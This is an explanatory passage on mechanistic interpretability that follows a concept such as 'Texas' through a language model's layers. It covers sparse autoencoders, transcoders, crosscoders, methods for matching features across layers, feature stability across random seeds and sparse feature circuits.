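# Following a concept through a language model's layers: per-layer dictionaries and cross-layer methods

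## What does it mean to follow a concept through the layers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what each layer does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its output, and its researchers often try to follow a concept through the layers.

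A concept, in the ordinary sense, is something a person would name, such as "Texas", "past tense" or "harmful request". A model may form a concept in one layer, carry it through several more and use it much later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to mean any reusable unit of information, including units people have no name for. They add that most research concerns those people can name.

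### Inside a transformer

This section is about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a capable model continues with "Austin". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public tool for inspecting models, shows a close variant of this prompt for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where every word is one token.

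Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This running vector is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. A layer contains two components, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of them computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step called normalization:

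$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at layer 10 is the token's starting vector plus everything ten attention blocks and ten MLPs have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, extracts some information from each token's vector, and adds the weighted sum to the vector at the current position. In the Dallas prompt, the model produces its answer at the word "in", which by itself has nothing to do with Texas. Whatever the model has computed at "Dallas" can reach "in" only through attention.

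The MLP works on one position at a time. In its classic form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each entry of the inner vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. It measures how far the incoming vector $h$ points along one direction, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (in the simplest case, one that sets negative values to zero), and adds its own output direction in proportion to the result.

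*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a layer can read what a much earlier layer added. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A concept found at layer 10 may therefore be one the model is about to use or one left over from layer 3.

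### Why single neurons make poor units

Looking for a single Texas neuron is an unreliable way to find the concept of Texas in a model. The residual stream has no neurons, and there is no reason to expect any single coordinate in it to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behavior. MLP neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

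The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could work. Suppose each concept $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, and the model represents several concepts at once as the sum $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of concept $i$. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles, but far more at almost right angles. Concepts whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other. If the directions for "Texas" and "violin" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, then a Texas signal of strength 10 also produces a false violin signal of strength 1. The model can tolerate this because most concepts are inactive most of the time, so collisions are rare, and a nonlinear function with a threshold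 can filter out the small false signals.

In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a network to compress five synthetic inputs of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the inputs were rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions. Any single axis of such a space overlaps with several of these directions, so a neuron on that axis would respond to several inputs and appear polysemantic.

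Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even where concepts do not outnumber neurons, and that some concepts seem to occupy curved or multi-dimensional shapes that a single direction does not capture. The case against neurons also has limits. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of the learned units meant to replace neurons, and that the mix of unrelated concepts appears across the neuron's wider range of activations. They also find that many of the learned units closely match single neurons, mostly in later layers.

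### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, and only a few are active on any token, then it should be possible to learn the directions from examples. This is dictionary learning, and its most common form in the study of language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A researcher picks one place in the model, say the residual stream after layer 10, runs a large body of text through the model, and collects the vector $h$ at every token. The SAE then learns to take each vector apart and rebuild it:

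$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The left-hand equation is the encoder, which produces a list $z$ with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Most entries are zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each feature has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's own space. The rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers. For a residual stream of 2,000 numbers, an expansion factor of 16 gives 32,000 features.

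A feature is a learned unit with an activation on each token and a direction it writes. Some papers call this unit a "latent", and *Toy Models of Superposition* uses "feature" for whatever inside the model the unit is supposed to detect. The distinction between the learned unit and the concept matters because the question is usually whether they correspond.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize a loss with two terms:

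$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. With this term alone, the SAE could spread each vector over thousands of features, and nothing would push individual features to line up with concepts. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and is scaled by $\lambda$, so it pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from few features. Neither term measures meaning. The method assumes that if the model's vectors are sums of a few concept directions, then rebuilding them accurately from as few features as possible will recover those directions.

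Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active features, but tiny adjustments don't change a count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize the sum of activations instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without using fewer features by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of the directions at one. The penalty also pushes activations below their proper size, even when a feature is clearly present. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token (TopK), or by learning a threshold for each feature and setting activations below it to zero (JumpReLU).

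Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does its job. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It needs a scope: Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, allow 360 active features per token, which sounds generous until one notices that the budget covers a model of 36 layers, or ten features per layer. The other number is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For a dictionary that predicts some target vector $y$ as $\hat{y}$, with $\bar{y}$ the average of $y$ over all tokens,

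$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert_2^2}$$

For an SAE, the target is $h$ itself. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Allowing more active features (a higher L0) generally lowers the error, so a comparison between dictionaries means little unless their L0 is similar. FVU also doesn't measure how important the missing variance is. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.1 has missed a tenth of the variance, which may include the concept an investigator cares about.

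After training, the features are identified only by number. A researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas". The label is a guess about what the feature represents, and several features may get the same label.

### Presence, sameness and use

Suppose the dictionary for layer 10 has a feature labeled "Texas", and that it is active at the final "in" of the Dallas prompt. If the label is right, the concept is present at layer 10. (If no such feature were active, the concept might still be present, because the dictionary might have failed to learn a feature for it.) We would still not know whether this is the same concept that was present at layer 5, or whether the model used it to reach "Austin".

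Features in different layers can share a label without being the same feature. Say the layer-5 dictionary also has a "Texas" feature, active at the word "Dallas". It might respond to the names of places in Texas, while the layer-10 feature responds to Texas as a state with a government and a capital. A person skimming the top examples could easily label both "Texas". The dictionaries don't show which features match, because each was learned separately, and feature 4,071 in one has no connection with feature 4,071 in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two standards for counting a feature as the same across layers, which are whether it keeps the same direction and whether it is active on the same inputs. These can give different answers, because a concept's direction may change from layer to layer, which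 is known as feature drift.

Whether the model uses the Texas feature to reach its answer is a further question. It could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have seen Dallas, "capital" and Austin together so often in training that it goes straight from Dallas and "capital" to Austin, with Texas active only because Dallas tends to activate it. The layer-10 feature would look the same in both cases. Texas might also be active on a prompt such as "The largest airport serving Dallas is", though the answer does not require it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a version of the Dallas prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the two-step route and a shortcut operating together.

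To find out whether the model uses the concept of Texas, an experimenter has to intervene. They can suppress the concept inside the model and check whether "Austin" becomes less likely, or replace it with California and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". A null result is still ambiguous, because another route through the model may compensate for the blocked one.

Evidence that a concept stays the same across layers is not evidence that the model uses it. The concept of Texas could survive unchanged from layer 5 to layer 10 just because no layer cancelled it. A model could also use what it had at layer 5 by converting it into something else, leaving nothing recognizable as the same concept at layer 10. For something to count as a feature in their sense, Barez and colleagues require that it both predict a concept and have a causal effect on behavior connected with that concept.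 SAE training rewards reconstruction and checks neither requirement, so both have to be tested separately.

### The four tools

Researchers follow concepts with four kinds of dictionary. All four have an encoder, a decoder and some pressure toward sparsity, but they differ in their inputs and in the outputs they are trained to produce.

| Tool | What its features read | What they predict | Layers a feature spans |
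|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations | One |
| Per-layer transcoder (PLT) | The input of one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP | One |
| Crosscoder | In the basic form, activations from several layers together | The activations at each of those layers | All the layers it covers, up to the whole model |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and of all later layers | From its own layer to the last |

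An SAE describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder describes a step by approximating an MLP's output from its input. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes both kinds and stresses that this difference means a transcoder is not an autoencoder. With transcoders at every layer, a researcher can build a replacement model, in which the transcoders' features run in place of the MLPs. This makes it easier to study how features are used, because the researcher can calculate how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. The calculation does not guarantee that the original model reaches the answer by the same steps.

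With SAEs and PLTs, researchers have to identify the same concept across layers after training, by matching features from one layer's dictionary to the next. A crosscoder instead learns features that span layers. Each feature has a single activation per token, shared by all the layers it covers, and a separate direction at each layer, so a concept's direction can change between layers and the concept can still count as one feature. A CLT feature also has one activation and many output directions, but it gets that activation from a single layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, following the order in which the model computes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* from CLT features.

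Neither kind of transcoder replaces attention. For the Dallas prompt, transcoder features can describe what an MLP does at "Dallas" and what a later MLP does at "in", but the original model's attention heads still carry information from one word to the other.

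## How are features from separate dictionaries matched?

Feature 512 in a layer-10 SAE has no built-in relation to feature 512 in a layer-11 SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Suppose feature 512 in a trained SAE is "Texas". If we shuffle the rows of the encoder and shuffle the columns of the decoder in the same way, the SAE still has the same features and rebuilds every vector exactly as before, but "Texas" moves from 512 to another number. The loss also stays the same, so nothing in training favors one ordering over another.

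To follow "Texas" from one layer to the next, a researcher has to work out which features correspond. The two main kinds of evidence are the directions the features write and the tokens on which they are active.

### Matching by direction

All layers share the residual stream, so directions at layers 10 and 11 are vectors in the same space. The simplest method takes a feature at layer 11, computes the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction at layer 10, and picks the highest:

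$$m(i) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\!\big(d_i^{(11)}, d_k^{(10)}\big)$$

Matching each feature to the most similar feature at layer 10 requires no text, only the weights of the two SAEs. This method always produces a match, even if no feature at layer 10 is similar, so researchers usually set a minimum similarity, often 0.7. Several features can also have the same match.

The alternative is to insist that each feature gets exactly one partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

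| | Layer 10: "Texas" | Layer 10: "US states" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11: "Texas" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Layer 11: "Texan cities" | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-cosine matching pairs both layer-11 features with "Texas". One-to-one assignment maximizes total similarity, which is 1.5 (0.7 + 0.8) for one pairing and 1.0 (0.9 + 0.1) for the other, so it pairs "Texas" with "US states" even though a nearly identical feature was available. This method makes sense if one dictionary is a reordered copy of the other, but less so if a broad feature in one corresponds to several narrow ones in the other.

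The choice between nearest-neighbor matching and the Hungarian algorithm seems to matter little in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matched the vast majority of features to their nearest neighbors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. But both comparisons used pairs of SAEs trained on the same layer, where close counterparts should be easiest to find.

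### SAE Match

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) was an early attempt to match whole dictionaries across layers. Its method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one pairing of features that minimizes the squared difference between the two SAEs' weights.

They added a step called folding. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs they used are of the JumpReLU kind, with a learned threshold $\theta$ for each feature. Decoder directions all have length one, but the vectors in the residual stream change in size from layer to layer, and the thresholds roughly follow them. Folding divides a feature's encoder weights by its threshold, multiplies its decoder direction by the same number, and sets the threshold to one. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder directions now have lengths that reflect the scale of their layer. The squared distance between two folded directions is

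$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta_j d_j \rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Every feature appears in exactly one pair, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total whatever the pairing, and only the last term affects which pairing is best. Matching folded decoder directions therefore amounts to maximizing total cosine similarity, with extra weight on pairs of features that have high thresholds. SAE Match also compares encoder weights, but decoder directions alone did about as well, and encoder weights alone did poorly.

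Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using feature labels from Neuronpedia. A language model rated each pair of matched features as the same, possibly the same or different, based on their labels. Folding improved the ratings. Almost no pairs were rated the same in the first layers, and the number rose only after layer 10. For features followed from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers.

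They attribute the poor matching in early layers mainly to uneven L0. In the SAEs they used, L0 varies between 59 and 141 over layers 0 to 4, and matching improved when they switched to SAEs with more similar values. Uneven L0 can't fully explain the problem, because layers 5 to 9 also matched badly even though L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. They also suggest that early features may be more polysemantic, which would make their labels hard to compare.

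They tested the effect of L0 more directly at layers 20 and 21, with five SAEs of different sparsity. They encoded the layer-20 vector, replaced each active feature with its layer-21 match, and measured how well the result approximated the real layer-21 vector. The variance explained peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAEs left out too much of the vector. With more than about 100, more features had to be matched, and the wrong matches added noise. But the model's next-word predictions kept improving as L0 rose, so the best L0 depends on the measure.

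Using the same swap to skip a layer did little damage to the model's predictions after layer 10. I would be careful about reading this as evidence that individual matches are correct.

The control in that experiment used no matching. It rebuilt the layer-20 vector with layer 20's own SAE and passed the reconstruction on. SAE Match performed only as well as this control in later layers and worse in earlier ones. The result mostly confirms that neighboring layers hold similar vectors.

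Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every *Gemma Scope* SAE started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. Two SAEs may learn similar features partly because they started with the same weights and trained on similar data. Balagansky and colleagues got a high error when they paired features by number, so the shared seed did not simply give matching features the same number.

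### Feature flow

SAE Match links one residual-stream dictionary to the next, but doesn't show what happened in between. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also compared each feature with dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs within the layer. They worked backward, using nearest-cosine matching, to ask where each feature came from:

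- If it resembles a feature in the previous residual stream but nothing in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably just passed it along. They call this feature translated.
- If it resembles a feature in the previous residual stream and also one in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably processed it.
- If it resembles only something in the attention or MLP output, it is probably newborn.
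- If it resembles nothing, cosine similarity can't explain where it came from.

Repeating this matching layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a feature back toward the start of the model. The graphs use short links because meanings were expected to change too much for direct matches between distant layers. In Gemma 2 2B, features whose only active predecessor was in the previous residual stream became more common from about layer 16, which suggests that later layers create fewer new features.

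They also tested the links at layers 6, 12 and 18 by subtracting a predecessor's contribution from the model's vector at one token and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest predecessor worked far better than removing one picked at random from the five nearest.

This is better evidence than cosine similarity alone, but links along the residual stream pass the test fairly easily. The stream carries vectors forward, so subtracting a direction at layer 10 also removes it from the layer-11 SAE's input. A layer-11 feature that writes nearly the same direction will usually be sensitive to that direction too, so it will weaken even if it represents something slightly different. The test shows that the model carries the direction forward, but not that the two features represent the same concept.

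### Matching by activation

A researcher can ignore directions and ask whether two features are active on the same tokens. With $a_i$ and $a_j$ as the activations of two features on the same token, and averages over a large body of text:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]}}$$

This measure is 1 if the activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the features are never active together. (An ordinary correlation subtracts the averages first, which changes little for features that are nearly always off.) It still works under feature drift. It needs a lot of text, especially for rare features, which is why Laptev and colleagues preferred to compare directions. It can also give a high score to features for different concepts that tend to occur together. For example, if most of the text that mentions Dallas is about Texas, the Dallas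 and Texas features will score as similar.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use activations differently, to represent each feature as a weighted cloud of points. They collect the tokens on which the feature is most active and weight them by activation, so that the weights add up to one. The points are the model's vectors for those tokens at a single reference layer. They use the same reference layer for every feature, whichever layer it came from, so all the clouds are in the same space.

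The distance between two features is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other, a quantity from the theory of optimal transport:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $z_p$ in the first cloud to point $z_q$ in the second, and $c$ is the cost of moving it. The moves must turn the first cloud's weights into the second's. The method matches each feature to the one at the smallest distance. Unlike with correlation, the two features don't have to be active on exactly the same tokens. A feature whose strongest examples mention Houston can match one whose examples mention San Antonio if the model represents those tokens similarly.

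Cao and colleagues compared this with the two earlier methods in three setups: consecutive layers, a middle layer with the last, and the first layer with the last. For each, they sampled 100 feature pairs. A language model wrote a caption for each feature and judged whether the two captions in a pair meant the same thing. The table gives the percentage of matches the model accepted. "Chained" means the match went through every layer in between.

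| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Feature flow, direct | SAE Match, direct | Feature flow, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
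| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

On GPT-2, optimal transport is only slightly ahead, and for consecutive layers its margin over feature flow is within the error bars. Its gains are large on Gemma, but the Gemma SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs, while the GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the residual stream. There is no particular reason to expect an MLP to write the same direction as the previous MLP, so methods that compare directions are at a disadvantage on Gemma.

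The judging may also favor optimal transport, because the captions come from the tokens on which each feature is active, and optimal transport uses those same tokens to find matches. A second measure, the model's loss when features are replaced with their matches, differed little between methods. For GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, the loss was 3.775 with optimal transport and 3.785 with a baseline whose matches the judge accepted only 8.6% of the time.

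The most convincing evidence for optimal transport comes from a test that didn't use captions. Cao and colleagues recorded how features in one Gemma layer responded to all 100 sums of two single digits. These responses show directly whether a feature tracks, for example, a first number of 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had proposed each match ranked optimal transport's matches well above those of the other methods. The test covered only a single layer, so it doesn't show that the method works as well between layers.

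### How errors add up along a chain

Even good matches between neighbors can make a poor chain. If each match is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the probability that ten in a row are right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

About two in three chains would contain a mistake. For nine in ten chains to contain no mistakes, about 99% of matches would have to be correct, but the highest figure for consecutive layers in the table is 68%.

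We can roughly check this reasoning against the table. Feature flow matched features between GPT-2's layers 5 and 6 with 66.2% accuracy. If all six links from layer 5 to layer 11 were equally accurate, and errors were independent, 8.4% of chains would be correct at every link. The measured figure is 7.8%. For SAE Match, the same calculation gives 3.0%, against a measured 6.8%.

Matching errors are probably not fully independent, because some features are likely to be hard to match at every layer. If the errors are concentrated in those features, more of the other chains stay correct throughout. In the extreme case where one feature in ten is always matched wrongly and the rest never are, 90% of chains are correct. A chain can also drift away from its original concept without any single bad match. If each step has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each change is in a new direction, the similarity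 between the first and last features after ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

Direct matching avoids the accumulation, and on GPT-2 it did far better than chaining. Results on Gemma were mixed, with SAE Match doing better with chaining than with direct matching between layers 12 and 25.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer

All these methods assume that a feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in the other. The easiest test is to train two SAEs on the same layer with the same data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. The model is identical in both cases, so any mismatch comes from the SAEs.

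Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was much larger. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

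Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more reassuring results. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their matching criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were smaller, which tends to increase overlap. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features often responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every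 run, but the SAEs seem to divide that region up differently.

A missing match between layers is therefore weak evidence that the features changed. If only 42% of features match between two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds, then a match rate of 40% between layers 10 and 11 doesn't show that the model changed the other 60%. Researchers need this same-layer comparison to know how many matches to expect when nothing has changed.

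The amount of training data also affects how many features match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common SAE design, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. Without the similarity cutoff, counting every feature whose encoder and decoder matched it to the same partner, the shares were 66.6% and 83.5%.

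That looser standard allows some odd pairs, such as a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so two SAEs can rebuild a model's vectors about equally well from largely different features.

### When are two features the same?

Whether two features match also depends on the kind of similarity used to compare them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of a language model. It distinguishes three kinds of similarity: the directions the features write, the tokens on which they are active, and how removing them changes the model's output.

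The first two can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct every vector perfectly. One SAE might have a "Texas" feature for sports articles, and another might have one for political articles. These features could write exactly the same direction without ever being active on the same token. Conversely, two features could always be active together but write directions at right angles.

The third kind of similarity depends on both. If the rest of the model were linear, so that it multiplied any change by a fixed matrix $J$, then

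$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho(i,j)\,\cos(J d_i, J d_j)$$

In that case, features that are rarely active together could not have similar effects, even if their directions were very similar. Real models are not linear, so this is an approximation that works best for small changes.

Matches can also be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues used optimal transport to divide each feature's weighted total activation among possible matches in the other SAE. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a match between two features whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". The match accounted for 98.75% of one feature but only 54.76% of the other, a difference that a yes-or-no answer would hide.

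The most direct test of whether matched features have the same effect comes from vision models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature, recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

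In the three settings Li tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none passed, so matching clearly does better than chance. But high similarity did not guarantee that a pair would pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, the usual cutoff, failed.

A formula from the same study helps explain why. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the activations, and $r$ the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. The error between the two features' contributions at their own layer is

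$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Li's lower-compute test predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25. If the activations are the same size and both similarities are 0.9, which most researchers would call an excellent match, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.81 = 0.38$, so the test predicts that the pair will fail. On the first set of test images, the test's predictions were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

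Li's percentages are for images and for changes of seed, so they aren't error rates for following a concept through a language model. The comparison is also harder to set up between layers, because layer 11 can react if an experimenter removes a feature at layer 10, but not if they remove its match after layer 11. The two removals could therefore have different effects even if both features represent the same concept.

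Some researchers try to build the correspondence into training instead. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. This produces closer correspondence between neighboring layers, though that is partly what the training rewards. Others apply a single dictionary to every layer, which works only if feature directions stay fairly stable across layers. Still others avoid matching by training a crosscoder.

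## How are per-layer dictionaries joined into a circuit?

Matching can suggest that features in layers 5 and 10 represent the same concept, but much of a computation links different concepts. For a model to answer the Dallas prompt in two steps, "Dallas" has to activate "Texas", and "Texas" has to raise the probability of "Austin". Researchers describe such links with a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges give the effect of one feature on another. They have built circuits from SAEs and from per-layer transcoders, and these two kinds of dictionary differ mainly in how they deal with the MLP.

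### Circuits built from SAEs

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia 70M, a small research model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. At each of these places they write the model's vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Because the error term is included, the right-hand side equals the original vector exactly. The model therefore runs as before, but the features are now intermediate variables that an experimenter can change. The errors held between 1% and 15% of the variance.

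To find out which features matter, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when the model reads "The teacher" but the experimenter sets that one feature to the value it has on "The teachers". Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Marks and colleagues estimate it from a gradient instead:

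$$\text{IE} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the feature's activations on the first and second prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once.

The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with a feature's activation, which is often false. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes 2 to a neuron whose other inputs add up to −1. The neuron's total input is 1, so it is active. The gradient predicts that removing the feature will lower the neuron's output by 2, but the output can't go below zero, so it falls by only 1. Integrated gradients, a method that takes more computation, averages the gradient at several points between the feature's original and changed activations. The neuron is active for only half of that range,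 so the average gradient is about 1, which matches the actual drop. In Pythia, the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too small for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten points.

They estimate edges similarly, by multiplying along the path. If a "plural subject" feature rises by 2, each unit of that rise adds 0.5 to a "plural verb" feature, and each unit of the "plural verb" feature adds 0.3 to the metric, then the edge's estimated effect on the metric is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Edges from one residual stream to the next need a correction. A feature at layer 3 affects the layer-4 stream directly and also through the attention block and MLP in between, which have nodes of their own, so the method subtracts those indirect contributions to avoid counting them twice. It then drops nodes and edges whose effects fall below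 a threshold.

The resulting circuits were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of those nodes are error terms, each a whole vector that can hold any number of concepts. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance dropped severely.

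A circuit small enough for a person to read may explain only a small part of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit was limited to 86 nodes so that each one could be labeled. The labels made sense. Some features detected the number of the subject, some detected the end of the clause, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. But this circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

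Sparse feature circuits have still had a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, without any training examples in which gender did not predict profession.

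### Why the links depend on the input

An SAE circuit is specific to the inputs used to build it. Suppose that in the example above, the neuron's other inputs add up to −3 on a different prompt. The feature still contributes 2, but the neuron is now off with or without it, so the feature has no effect, even though the model's weights are the same.

A real MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For a feature before the MLP with activation $z$, a feature after it with activation $z'$, and an MLP output $y$, the gradient-based link is

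$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active and how strongly, so it can differ for every token.

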